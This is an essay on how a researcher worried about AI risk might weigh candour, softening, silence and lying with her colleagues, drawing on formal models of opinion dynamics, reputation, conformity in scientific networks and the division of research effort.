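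She is probably right about repeated runs, because another field, statistics, already agrees with her. Hanson suggests in *How to be a usually right contrarian* that someone who learns the accepted results of several fields will find contradictions between them, and can then work out which field is more likely to be wrong. Any statistician would tell her colleagues that one run of each method can't show whether a small difference is due to chance. The 0.9 applies only to this general point. She can be much less sure that a particular published improvement is false.

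She should also raise the complaint about runs first. She could do this without accusing anyone else by repeating the experiments in her own papers and publishing whatever she finds. If some of her improvements disappear, her colleagues may trust her more for saying so. She would learn how they react to a small disagreement before she risked a large one.

Hanson's *Prefer Contrarian Questions* suggests how she might raise AI risk. He advises people who enjoy disagreeing to disagree about which questions deserve study, but to answer them with standard assumptions and methods. Academics know that their fields follow fashions and favour topics that let them show off difficult methods, so they will often admit that a subject has been neglected. They are also used to colleagues who overrate the importance of their own topic. She could argue that almost nobody in her department studies how a trained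 model behaves once people stop supervising it closely, and then study this with the usual baselines and error bars. Even the 8 per cent she reached after allowing for her colleagues' views would justify the work, so her case would not depend on her estimate of one in five, which she can give if asked.

Others are better placed to complain about hiring. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which thousands of organisations have signed, already tells universities not to judge researchers by where they publish. Repeating this at seminars would probably gain her little and would irritate people who can't immediately change the policy. On a hiring committee of five, however, she might have an even chance of changing the decision instead of one in ten. That would raise the value of speaking from 0.5 to 2.5, enough to justify a 20 per cent loss of attention even if she has already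 voiced the other two disagreements. She could keep quiet about hiring until the committee meets, then argue hard.

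## What does a person lose by softening what they say?

Once the researcher has decided to raise AI risk with her colleagues, she has to choose what to tell them. She could give her own estimate of 20 per cent, but she suspects they would take her more seriously if she said 5. She could also discuss a related topic without giving a number, or wait a few years and hope the subject becomes respectable.

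### Silence, emphasis, softening and lying

The economists Hauk and Ortega note that people may be reluctant to express an unusual view, and that the same pressure can lead them to express a view they don't hold. A researcher under this pressure might stay silent about AI risk, or she might lie, stating something she believes is false so that others will believe it. She also has two options between silence and lying. She can rely on emphasis, saying only things she believes but picking the ones her audience will accept, such as that nobody in the department studies how models behave without supervision. Or she can soften what she says, stating a milder or more acceptable view than the one she holds.

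Whether softening is also lying can depend on a word or two. If a researcher believes the probability of something is 20 per cent, "I'd put it at 5 per cent" is a lie, but "I'd put it above 5 per cent" is true, although most listeners will assume that her estimate isn't far above 5.

These choices would look different to a colleague who later learned that she had believed 20 all along. If she had stayed silent, he might wonder why, but she would have told him nothing false. If she had relied on emphasis, everything she told him would still be true. If she had said 5, he would have a reason to doubt her other numbers, including the ones in her papers.

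Even if the researcher says nothing, colleagues who know she has read about AI risk may wrongly assume that she agrees with them. In the model in *Political Correctness and Elite Prestige* (Hauk, 2022), people with unorthodox views are less likely to express them when their peers keep quiet. The researcher's silence could likewise discourage a student who shares her worry from voicing it.

### The price of meeting people halfway

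Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity*, worked out what softening does to a person's influence when people learn by averaging the opinions they hear. In each round of discussion, everyone states

(1 − δ) × *own opinion* + δ × *what the others are saying*.

A candid person has a δ of zero, and a person with a δ close to 1 says nearly what everyone else says. After each round, people update their real opinions by averaging them with the opinions the others stated, using fixed weights that represent how closely they listen to each of the others. The group eventually agrees if nobody exaggerates, everyone gives their own opinion some weight, and each person's views can reach everyone else at least indirectly.

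Suppose the group is the researcher and one colleague, and each gives the other's stated opinion the same weight as their own. She starts at 20 per cent and he starts at 1. If both are candid, they agree on 10.5. Now suppose she softens with a δ of 0.5, so she says 10.5 while he says 1. He moves halfway from 1 to 10.5, which is 5.75. She moves halfway from 20 to 1, which is 10.5. In the next round he moves to 6.9 and she moves to 8.1, and they eventually agree on 7.3.

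She moves twice as far as he does in every round, because he hears only half of the gap between them and she hears all of it. In general, she moves 1 point for every 1 − δ points that he moves, so her share of the final opinion is

(1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

| Softening (δ) | What she says first | Her share of the final opinion | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.50 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 0.33 | 7.3% |
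| 0.9 | 2.9% | 0.09 | 2.7% |

Softening also changes what she ends up believing. With a δ of 0.5, her final estimate is 7.3 per cent instead of 10.5, although she never believed her own softened statements. Because she hid her high estimate, her colleague kept giving low ones, and she treated those as evidence.

In a larger group, a person's influence also depends on *w*, which measures how much others listen to them, directly or through other people. Person *i*'s share of the final opinion is

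(1 − δ*ᵢ*)*wᵢ* / Σ*ⱼ*(1 − δ*ⱼ*)*wⱼ*.

A person's influence rises with their position in the network and falls with their conformity. If everyone softens equally, the δs cancel and nobody loses influence. But if the colleague softens by half and the researcher is candid, her share of influence rises to two thirds. Candor therefore gives a researcher more influence in a department where everyone else hedges.

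In the formula, exaggerating also raises a person's share. If the researcher said 29.5 per cent when she believed 20 (a δ of −0.5), her share would rise to 0.6. If both people exaggerate enough, they never agree. In one of the paper's examples, two people's opinions converge when δ is −0.6 for both, but move further and further apart when it is −0.75. Exaggerating is poor advice for the researcher, because the listeners in the model never learn to discount someone who does it.

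Buechel and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Chan and Misra that found that opinion leaders are more willing than their followers to stand out. Their model offers the explanation that being willing to stand out makes people more influential, but the influence may have come first. Hollander would expect people who already have a following to feel freer to be different.

### When softening makes a group more accurate

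An influential person may spread a mistake. To study this, Buechel and colleagues assumed that each person starts with an independent estimate of some true value. The estimates are right on average, but some people's are noisier than others'.

In one of their examples, two people listen to each other unequally. The first is the worse judge, with an average squared error of 6 against the second's 4, but has four times as much influence when both are candid. The opinion they then agree on has an average squared error of 4, so the second person gains no accuracy from the conversation. If the first person softens heavily (a δ of 5/6), his share of the final opinion falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the error falls to 2.4, the lowest they can reach by averaging. If the second person softens instead (a δ of 5/9), the error rises to 4.9.

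Softening helps the group when a person has more influence than the quality of their information warrants. If a few members keep a substantial share of the influence no matter how many people join, even a very large group may never settle on the truth if everyone is candid, but it can if those few members conform enough.

A famous scientist whose guesses about AI are widely reported might therefore help the field by holding back. But unlike people in the model, who can only state an opinion, he can add that his guess is no better than anyone else's. That would reduce his influence without misleading anybody. The researcher has no such following on AI risk, so she has less reason to hold back.

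The result also depends on people's errors being independent. If her colleagues all underestimate the risk for the same reason, softening what she says by any amount leaves the department further from the truth.

### If candour costs attention

In this model, a colleague gives the researcher's stated opinion the same weight whether she says 20 per cent or 5 per cent. Buechel and colleagues list these fixed weights among their simplifying assumptions, and mention other models in which people listen only to opinions close to their own.

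Candour may make a colleague listen less to a researcher. Softening shrinks the gap between what she says and what he believes by a fraction δ, so, roughly, candour moves him further unless it reduces the weight he gives her by a larger fraction than δ. If δ is 0.5, candour is better unless it reduces that weight by more than half. The same threshold applies to where the two of them finally agree, because her influence relative to his is proportional to (1 − δ) times the weight he gives her.

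If she says 5 when she believes 20 and he believes 1, she gives up 15 of the 19 points between them, a δ of about 0.79. Softening that much is worthwhile only if candour would lose her more than 79 per cent of his attention. With the invented weights used earlier, candour lost her 80 per cent, so softening was only slightly better. A small concession is easier to justify, since saying 15 instead of 20 is worthwhile if candour would lose her more than about 26 per cent of his attention.

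This threshold is based only on her influence on AI risk. If her colleague also stopped listening to her about repeated runs, that loss would be another reason to soften her figure. But she may find it hard to correct a softened figure later. If she says 5 this year and 20 next year, he will ask what changed. If nothing has, she must either admit that she misled him or invent a reason.

### The adviser who doesn't want to look biased

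Listeners may also infer a speaker's motives from what she says. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she tells a policy maker this, he learns something useful, but he also thinks she is slightly more likely to be racist, so he will discount her advice on other matters. To avoid this, she may recommend a policy she believes is mistaken. In the model, she cares about her reputation only because she wants the policy maker to make good decisions, now and later.

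In a simple numerical example, an official asks an adviser whether a new AI model is dangerous. The official initially thinks the chance is 50%. An honest adviser runs tests that are right three times out of four and reports the result. The official thinks 80% of advisers are honest and 20% are alarmists, who say "dangerous" whatever their tests show. After he acts, he learns whether the model was dangerous.

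Suppose the model is dangerous. Of the 80 honest advisers, 60 get the right result and say "dangerous", and 20 get the wrong one and say "safe". All 20 alarmists say "dangerous". So 80 advisers give a correct warning, and 60 of them, or 75 per cent, are honest. Giving a correct warning therefore lowers the official's trust in an adviser from 80 per cent to 75 per cent.

If the model turns out to be safe, 20 honest advisers and 20 alarmists will have warned him, so his trust in each of them falls to 50 per cent. Only honest advisers ever say "safe", so he fully trusts anyone who says it, even if they turn out to be wrong. Morris proves that in his mathematical model, whenever advice conveys anything, giving the answer a biased person would favour lowers an adviser's reputation, even if that answer is correct.

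An honest adviser whose tests show danger could therefore gain trust by saying "safe", but the lie would make the official's decision worse. Suppose the harm from his decision is measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between his probability of danger and the outcome (1 if dangerous, 0 if safe). If she says "dangerous", he puts the chance of danger at 67 per cent, and the expected harm is 0.19. If she says "safe", he puts it at 25 per cent, and the expected harm is 0.44. Her better reputation would reduce the expected harm from a second decision of the same kind by only about 0.007, so she would lie only if the second decision mattered about 34 times as much as the first.

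On these numbers, wanting to give good advice later rarely justifies lying about anything serious. Morris also concludes that advice is certain to become worthless only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones. But he points out that advisers may want a good reputation for other reasons, such as being promoted or hired again. These reasons could tempt someone to lie about a serious danger.

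If honest advisers start to hide warnings, the official learns less from every adviser. The table shows what happens if the alarmists don't change their behavior.

| Honest advisers who hide a "dangerous" result | Chance of danger after "dangerous" | Chance of danger after "safe" | Trust in an adviser whose warning was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 25% | 75% |
| Half | 63% | 42% | 60% |
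| All | 50% | 50% | 0% |

As more honest advisers hide their results, a larger share of those who give warnings are alarmists, so an honest adviser who gives a warning loses more trust. When all the honest advisers hide their results, the official is back to an even chance whatever he hears. In Morris's full model the alarmists also adjust, and if later decisions matter enough, the advice carries no information and the honest advisers' efforts to look different from the alarmists achieve nothing.

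The official's suspicion also does some good. Alarmists who care about their reputation sometimes tell the truth to protect it, and the official gradually learns whom to trust. Morris found that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of information.

His result holds only if listeners suspect a bias in one known direction. Many of the researcher's colleagues would suspect her of alarmism. If she visited an AI safety institute, people there might instead suspect her of making excuses for the industry, and she would then be tempted to hide reassuring results. If listeners suspect both biases equally and there are only two possible answers, honest advisers can tell the truth. With more possible answers, advisers tend to give ones closer to the middle.

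The result also holds only if the adviser can't prove what she saw. The researcher can publish her repeated runs for anyone to check, so she has little need to soften that complaint. But she can't do the same for a judgement that the risk is one in five.

Audiences can also reward experts for taking unpopular positions. In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) extended the model and found circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular side to improve their reputations. This might work on an audience that has come to see agreeable experts as manipulative. So a listener can't assume that a blunt speaker is sincere.

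Morris distinguishes all this from harmless tact, in which speakers choose gentler words and listeners work out what they mean. If everyone in the researcher's department knows that "a risk worth taking seriously" means at least one in ten, she loses nothing by using the phrase there. But a government minister who reads it won't know that it means that.

### Keeping quiet until it is safe

In *The Kolmogorov option* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends people who stay silent because they can't win. He names the strategy after Andrey Kolmogorov, who laid the foundations of modern probability theory and worked in the Soviet Union throughout Stalin's rule without publicly criticising it. Aaronson thinks Kolmogorov served the truth better by protecting a small area where people could still pursue it than he would have by speaking out. Kolmogorov founded schools for gifted children,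 quietly protected Jewish mathematicians from discrimination, and made himself useful to the state by working on artillery during the war.

Aaronson argues that under such a regime nearly everyone already knows the forbidden facts on some level, so stating them corrects few misconceptions. Most of the authorities regard dissent as a sin and don't consider the arguments, and a better argument only makes the dissenter seem more cunning. People who attack the orthodoxy alone are defeated. He therefore advises dissenters to build "fortresses of truth" in subjects the authorities don't care about, look for a common enemy, and wait until the orthodoxy is weak enough for many people to speak together. He accepts that this may not happen in their lifetimes.

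Kolmogorov's own life shows a weakness in the plan. In 1936 he joined other mathematicians in testifying against his former mentor, Nikolai Luzin, by many accounts because the police threatened to reveal his relationship with another man. Silence protects people only until those in power demand a statement. Then they have to say something false or risk everything the silence was protecting. Kolmogorov did speak out in 1940, when he published a paper supporting Mendelian genetics while the agronomist Trofim Lysenko was campaigning against it.

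The blogger Scott Alexander took up the argument later in 2017 in "Kolmogorov Complicity and the Parable of Lightning". He imagined a society that punishes anyone who denies that thunder comes before lightning. A prudent scientist can work around this seemingly harmless falsehood, but honest and curious people who haven't learned to be prudent keep noticing the truth and saying so. The defenders of the dogma then have to punish these people and eventually attack the institutions and ways of thinking that produce them. Alexander still thought that prudent scientists should avoid a public fight, but he wanted them to tell younger people in private which ideas were dangerous to discuss and admit that some of those ideas might be true.

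Several readers who commented on Aaronson's essay thought he had made silence look too respectable. One accepted that Galileo was right to recant, because nobody would die from believing the wrong astronomy for a while. But this reader noted that many people died because of Lysenko's theories, so even a small chance of preventing those deaths might have justified the risk of speaking out. Another said that North Korean scientists who reasoned like Kolmogorov had given their government nuclear missiles. A third wondered whether a few people must make doomed attacks before a larger revolt can start. But another reader doubted that cases like Galileo's still exist, and complained that people who compare themselves to him often know less about the subject than the experts they attack.

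If the researcher's estimate is even roughly right, AI risk is more like Lysenko's theories than Galileo's astronomy, because people could die while the field slowly changes its mind. She also has much less to fear than Kolmogorov did, since her colleagues can turn down her grant applications but can't send her to prison. Their disagreement with her is mostly sincere, so telling them what she thinks might teach them something. The case for silence is therefore weak in her situation, although she could still follow Aaronson's advice to do good work in an area nobody objects to.

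If she waits, she should first decide what would make her speak. Otherwise she can always find a reason to wait another year, especially if her position keeps improving and she has more to lose. For example, she might promise a friend to give her estimate publicly if an anonymous poll shows that a third of the department puts the risk above one in ten.

### Does a speaker come to believe what she says?

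A researcher whose real estimate is 20 per cent, but who plans to say 5 per cent for ten years before speaking plainly, assumes that her estimate won't change in the meantime. The psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, gives a reason to doubt this. According to the theory, people find it unpleasant to act against their beliefs and often relieve the discomfort by changing the belief.

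In a standard test called induced compliance, psychologists ask students to write in favour of something they oppose. They remind some students that they are free to refuse, and simply tell the others to write. Students who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so the theory predicts that they will change their attitudes more.

Older experiments often found large effects in small samples. One published by Croyle and Cooper in 1983 had only ten students in each condition and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations. Two later meta-analyses estimated the effect at 0.81 and 0.51.

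Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a preregistered new version of Croyle and Cooper's experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Students had up to five minutes to write arguments for an unwelcome policy, such as higher tuition fees, and some were reminded that they could refuse. The reminder made students feel freer. Those who received it rated their freedom at 6.5 out of 9, compared with 4.4 for the others. But it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Average support for the policy afterwards was 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it.

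The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.04, so any effect of free choice in this experiment must have been tiny. David Vaidis, who led the project, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, "we did not replicate the effect of choice on attitude change".

Earlier researchers had often excluded students who refused to write the essay or argued for the wrong side, and these could make up a fifth of a group. Vaidis and colleagues point out that these students probably had the strongest opinions, so excluding them makes the rest look easier to persuade. Their main analysis included these students, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

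Students who chose to write in favour of the unwelcome policy did end up with different attitudes from students who chose to write about something neutral. So arguing for a position may shift a person's belief, even if discomfort about that choice isn't the reason. The students may have persuaded themselves while thinking of arguments, or they may have wanted to seem consistent.

Psychologists are still debating what the failed replication means for the theory. A later preprint, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, looks outside the laboratory at military conscription, fraternity hazing and prophetic groups, including the one studied in *When Prophecy Fails*. Like researchers in their careers, people in these situations commit far more than five minutes to what they are doing. But serving as a conscript is different from repeatedly telling people a number you don't believe.

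Whenever a student or reporter asked about her 5 per cent, the researcher would have to think of reasons why the risk was no higher, and she might begin to find them convincing. She would avoid most of this danger if she relied on emphasis instead, because she would be arguing only for things she already believed. If she does soften, she should keep a private, dated record of her real estimate and the reasons for it. If in ten years she really does believe 5 per cent, she can then check whether any new evidence explains the change.

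## What happens to a field when its members conform, and should dissent be divided among them?

In 1846 the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis took a post at the Vienna General Hospital, which had two maternity clinics. Student doctors delivered the babies in his clinic, and about 10 per cent of their patients died of childbed fever. In the other clinic, which trained midwives, 3 to 4 per cent died. The following March, a colleague died of a similar illness after being cut during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that the student doctors, who often came straight from autopsies, were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers. He made them wash their hands in a chlorinated solution, and deaths fell sharply.

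Most other doctors rejected the practice. Many took offence at the idea that a gentleman's hands could be unclean, and the "cadaverous particles" that Semmelweis blamed did not fit their theories of disease. He lost his post in Vienna. Behavioral Scientist's *How Misinformation Can Spread Among Scientists* reports that he then brought the death rate below 1 per cent at a small hospital in Budapest, but the profession still ignored him. He died in 1865, after guards at a mental hospital beat him.

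Some of his colleagues may have suspected that he was right and still not washed their hands, because nobody around them did. If so, they did more harm than someone who merely keeps an opinion private. If they had washed their hands, the death rate among their patients might also have persuaded the next doctor.

### Copying what colleagues do

Weatherall and O'Connor model conformity among scientists in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. A succeeds half the time and B somewhat more often, but nobody knows this at the start. After each round, the scientists see their own results and those of their neighbours, the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs correctly.

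If they cared only about success, they would always choose the option they thought was better. But they also gain an amount *k* for each neighbour who made the same choice in the last round, and lose *k* for each who didn't. Choosing A is therefore worth

*k*(*a* − *b*) + *expected success of A*,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of neighbours who chose A and B. Choosing B is worth *k*(*b* − *a*) plus the expected success of B.

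Suppose A is comparing training methods with a single run and B is repeating the runs. The researcher has five neighbours, all of whom use A. She expects A to succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.6. A is worth 5*k* + 0.5 to her and B is worth 0.6 − 5*k*, so she chooses A if *k* is above 0.01. She still believes B is better, but she never tries it, so neither she nor her neighbours learn anything more about it.

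Her choice depends on who else has switched. If one of the five switches to B, *k* has to be above about 0.017 to keep her from switching too. If she has only two neighbours and they disagree with each other, their pressures on her cancel out and she does what she thinks best, however much she wants to conform.

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten scientists with random connections, in which B succeeded 55 per cent of the time. Without conformity, the group correctly settled on B in 96 per cent of the simulations. When *k* was 0.1, everyone ended up using B in only 55 per cent of the simulations and A in 44 per cent. This value of *k* represents a strong wish to conform, since a scientist with one more neighbour using A than B would choose A unless she thought B was at least 20 percentage points more successful. The true difference was only 5 percentage points.

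These groups would also have looked much more united than they were to anyone who judged them by their methods sections. With *k* at 0.1, all ten scientists did the same thing in 99 per cent of the simulations, but all ten believed in it in only about 16 per cent.

Strong conformity does even more damage when there are more options. With *k* at 0.5 and five options, groups found the best one 19 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random. Without conformity, they found it more than 88 per cent of the time.

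### Who feels pressure from whom

When conformity was very weak, the shape of the network made little difference to these results. But when *k* was 0.1, groups arranged in a ring, where each person has two neighbours, ended up using B in 87 per cent of simulations. Turning the ring into a wheel, by adding one person in the middle connected to everyone, cut this to 57 per cent.

A ring does well because people on the border between a stretch of A-users and a stretch of B-users have one neighbour of each kind. The pressures on them to conform cancel, so they can follow the evidence, and the better option spreads along the ring. In the wheel, the person in the middle has the most influence and is also under the most pressure. Everyone else has three neighbours instead of two, so the pressures on them can never cancel exactly.

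Some groups split permanently. Weatherall and O'Connor simulated two tight cliques joined by a single link. When the wish to conform was strong enough, the cliques settled on different options, A and B, in a quarter to a half of runs. The person in the A clique with a friend in the B clique learned that B was better but kept using A because the rest of her clique did. The researcher could easily end up in the same position if she has friends at an AI safety institute. What she hears from them will not reach her department unless she acts on it.

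Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe a related model by Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel in which people conform mainly to members of their own social group. The presence of outsiders weakens the pressure to conform, and mixed groups learn better than uniform ones when that pressure is mild.

Conformity does less harm when one option is much better than the other. Weatherall and O'Connor compare Semmelweis with Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English aristocrat who visited Turkey in the early 1700s. She saw people there protect themselves from smallpox by putting pus from an infection into a small scratch. English physicians distrusted the method. Even Charles Maitland, who had overseen the procedure on her son in Turkey, was reluctant to perform it in front of his colleagues in England. In 1722, Princess Caroline had two of her daughters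 treated, and the English nobility quickly followed.

The nobility were deciding about their own children during a smallpox outbreak, whereas childbed fever mostly threatened poor women whom the Viennese doctors did not know. Caroline could also influence almost everyone and had little need to please them, an advantage that nobody in the model has. A famous scientist may be in a similar position, unlike a head of department who depends on the goodwill of the whole staff.

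In another version, the scientists occasionally ignored their neighbours and did what they believed was best. The more often they did this, the more likely the group was to learn the truth, because scientists with correct beliefs then produced some evidence for them. Conformity still did harm in nearly every kind of network. The exception was a group in which everyone was connected, where conformity could help by stopping them all from rushing to the same conclusion.

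The researcher could apply this without dissenting in every paper. If she repeats the runs in one paper out of five and publishes what she finds, her colleagues will get evidence they would otherwise lack, and her other papers will look normal.

Nobody has shown that conformity made Semmelweis's colleagues reject his results. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that his colleagues may have been too sure of their own theories to be persuaded, or may have thought him a crank and distrusted his figures. Weatherall and O'Connor are confident that conformity generally harms a group's choices, because it did so under almost all the settings they tried. They present the permanent splits only as a possibility.

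### Saying what colleagues say

In that model, scientists show each other their results. People outside a specialty, and often inside it, mostly hear each other's opinions. Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, modelled a group whose members take turns to receive some private evidence and then announce whether they think a claim is true. Each person gives a weight α to saying what she believes and 1 − α to agreeing with her neighbours. She says the claim is true if

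α(2*P* − 1) + (1 − α)(2*N* − 1) > 0,

where *P* is how likely she thinks it is and *N* is the share of her neighbours who have said it is true.

Someone with an α of 0.8 whose neighbours are evenly divided says "true" whenever she thinks the claim is more likely than not. If her neighbours all say "false", she contradicts them only if *P* is above 0.625. Someone with an α below 0.5 would never contradict them, even if she were certain the claim was true.

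The listeners don't know anyone's α, but they know that people conform, and they allow for it. They learn little from someone who agrees with all her neighbours, because she could have many reasons for doing so. They learn most from someone who contradicts all of them, since she must care a great deal about honesty and have strong evidence, but few people do this. On average, listeners learn most from people whose neighbours are evenly split, because those people can say what they think without losing anything.

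Mohseni and Williams proved that a group like this always reaches the truth eventually. In simulations of 100 turns, rings had the most accurate beliefs at the end. Rings were also the most likely to settle on the better option in the other model when conformity was strong. The least accurate groups were stars, in which one central person is everyone else's only neighbour. With a single neighbour, they always face unanimous pressure.

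This should give the researcher some encouragement. If she tells the department "one in five", her colleagues have reason to treat it as stronger evidence than another "one in a hundred". But some people in real departments enjoy disagreeing or gain a reputation from it, and nobody in the model does. If her colleagues think she is one of those people, they learn less from her dissent. So she has a reason to be known for agreeing with the field where she does agree, apart from any tolerance it earns her. Her colleagues can then see that she doesn't object to everything.

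### When following the majority helps

Conformity can also make a group more accurate. Using a third model, the philosopher Kevin Zollman concluded in *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (2010) that conformity makes people more reliable in some contexts, and that some ways of reducing it don't help even where it does harm.

In the model Weatherall and O'Connor describe, each person starts with one piece of private evidence and states an opinion. After that, people adopt whichever opinion most of their neighbours hold. Suppose nine people can all hear each other, and each person's initial opinion has an independent 70 per cent chance of being right. The majority is then right about 90 per cent of the time, so most people improve their chances by joining it. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 27 per cent of the time, and following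 it makes everyone worse off.

The three models give such different results partly because people conform in different ways. In Zollman's model, people defer to others by changing their own beliefs. In the other two, people keep their beliefs and conform only in public, through what they say in Mohseni and Williams's model and through what they do in Weatherall and O'Connor's.

The models also make different assumptions about evidence. In Zollman's model, people get all their evidence at the beginning and can share it only by stating opinions, so copying the majority is the only way they can pool it. Weatherall and O'Connor's scientists can see each other's data, so they gain much less from copying. In Mohseni and Williams's model, people keep receiving evidence whatever they say in public, and a few of them care about almost nothing but honesty, so the truth eventually becomes known. In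 Weatherall and O'Connor's model, evidence about an option stops when everyone stops using it, so a mistake can last indefinitely.

Even there, copying sometimes helps a little. In a ring, it could cut the rounds a group needed to settle on the better option by a quarter or more, while hardly changing how often the group succeeded. According to Yang and Grenier's *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, social influence helped real groups in some experiments and hurt them in others.

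The researcher can therefore ask where the evidence on each disagreement comes from. If nobody repeats runs, nobody finds out which improvements were real, so a field that conforms could go on making that mistake for decades. A department that hires only on paper counts never learns how the people it turned down would have done. As companies release more capable systems, some evidence about AI risk will arrive whatever her colleagues say. But much of it will exist only if somebody designs the tests, and people who avoid the topic won't.

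### If everyone saves their dissent for one subject

The earlier rule for choosing which disagreements to voice was based on the attention one person would lose. Katja Grace, whose accounts of weirdness suggested different forms of that rule, also asked what would happen if everyone followed such advice. Suppose each person thinks hard about one subject, argues for their view of it, and takes the most common position on everything else. Conformity would then decide almost every question, and the thought each person had put into their own subject would hardly matter.

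For example, suppose a field of 100 researchers is wrong about all 20 of its disputed questions, and every researcher privately knows it. If each of them voices one dissent, spread evenly over the questions, then on every question 5 people say the field is wrong and 95 repeat the usual view. A poll of their stated views would find 95 per cent support for each of the 20 mistakes. For dissenters to be a majority on every question, each researcher would have to speak up on at least 11 of them.

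The example is extreme because most people in a real field have no considered view on most questions, but this also suggests an easy remedy. The other 95 could say "I haven't looked into it" instead of repeating the usual view. Anyone asking around would then find that 5 people had studied the question and that nobody informed disagreed with them. Few people lose credibility by admitting they haven't studied something. The researcher can also avoid repeating the usual view about hiring, even though she decided to keep quiet until the committee meets. If someone asks her at lunch, she can say she has doubts and would want to see evidence, instead of agreeing that counting papers works well.

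This remedy doesn't help with practices, because a researcher who writes a paper has to either repeat her runs or not. If she doesn't, hers becomes one more paper that makes single runs look normal.

Silence can also hide what people need. Grace points out that if nearly all gay people had kept quiet about being gay to avoid seeming unusual, nobody would have known how much it mattered to treat them better. But she also recognizes that using different standards causes problems. She had learned to type on an unusual keyboard layout and suffered for it in an exam where the computers allowed only the normal one. A field that agrees on its test sets saves everyone a lot of similar trouble.

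She was unsure how much weirdness would be best for society, but thought it very unlikely to be the amount individuals would choose for themselves. Her argument gives the researcher a reason to voice somewhat more disagreement than the earlier rule recommends, because honest disagreement also benefits people who are trying to find out what the field really thinks.

### Dividing up the research

People can also divide the research itself. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a field often does better if its members work on different approaches, even when they all agree on which approach is most promising. The first few people to work on an approach usually add more to its chance of success than the last few.

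Suppose ten researchers face a problem. If all ten use the popular approach, they have a 60 per cent chance of solving it. If one leaves, the other nine have a 59 per cent chance, and the one who left has a 10 per cent chance with an unpopular approach. The chance that at least one approach works is then

1 − 0.41 × 0.90 ≈ 63 per cent.

The field gains three points because one person worked on something that will probably fail. But if all ten choose the approach most likely to succeed, none of them will leave it.

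Kitcher thought the desire for credit could solve this. Suppose a successful approach earns one unit of credit, which the people working on it share equally. Someone who stays with the crowd can expect 0.60/10 = 0.06 units, while someone who leaves can expect 0.10. A researcher who wants credit therefore leaves, which benefits the field.

Credit doesn't always draw someone to the unpopular approach. If that approach had only a 5 per cent chance, the field would still gain about a point from having one person on it, but a researcher who switched to it would expect 0.05 units of credit instead of 0.06, so nobody would switch. The incentive also fails if Hanson is right that a more prestigious latecomer will take some of the credit for an unpopular approach that works. If the latecomer takes half, the expected credit for switching falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and again nobody switches.

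A researcher choosing what to work on should ask how many others are already working on it. If a thousand people are improving image classifiers and three are testing how models behave without supervision, she may add more by joining the three. She doesn't need to think that AI risk is the most likely source of disaster or that her own method will probably work, and she doesn't have to tell anyone they are wrong.

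Does the credit system produce the right number of people who take such risks? Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, argues that there is no reason to expect it. By a maverick he means someone who works on projects that could have a large impact but may well fail, which is not quite the same as a dissenter. In his model, a scientist's expected credit per year is

*c* × *p* × λ,

where *c* is the impact of a project if it succeeds, *p* is its chance of success and λ is the number of projects she can complete in a year. She can raise one of these only by lowering another. Someone who aims for more impact, for instance, must accept a lower chance of success, slower work, or both.

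Heesen proved that, under fairly general assumptions about these trade-offs, each scientist has exactly one choice that maximises her credit. That choice depends on her skills, not on what the field lacks. In his example, one scientist does best with a success rate of about 0.52 and an impact of 0.38, while another does best with those figures reversed, and both expect the same credit. If most people in a field resemble the first scientist, the field will be cautious, whether or not it needs more mavericks.

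A funder could offer extra rewards for impact. When Heesen made credit proportional to the square of impact, the best choice rose from 0.38 to 0.53 for the first scientist and from 0.52 to 0.64 for the second. Everyone became bolder, but the proportions of the two kinds of people in the field stayed the same. Michael Strevens, another philosopher, has argued that credit in proportion to impact spreads people well across research problems, so changing the reward to get more mavericks might spread them less well.

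Heesen assumes that people want only credit and that their trade-offs stay much the same over a career, and neither assumption is entirely true. Still, his result gives the researcher reason not to infer that the field needs more risky work on AI just because such work suits her, or that she is the person to do it just because the field needs more.

### How long should disagreement last?

A field that never settled anything would be useless. Zollman therefore argued for "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends. In his simulations, scientists who wanted only the truth and saw everyone's results sometimes abandoned the better option after a run of unlucky results. Less connected groups took longer to reach a conclusion but were right more often, because some members hadn't seen those results and kept testing.

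Zollman's main historical example was the stomach ulcer. As Wu and O'Connor recount, a very influential 1954 study persuaded researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the bacterial theory of ulcers was neglected until Marshall and Warren revived it. If fewer researchers had heard of the study, some might have kept looking for bacteria. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) re-examines whether the study was the main reason researchers dropped the theory, so the story is safer as an illustration than as proof.

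The benefit of having fewer connections also depends on the model's settings, as *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) found. It would be rash to tell scientists, on this evidence, to stop reading each other's work.

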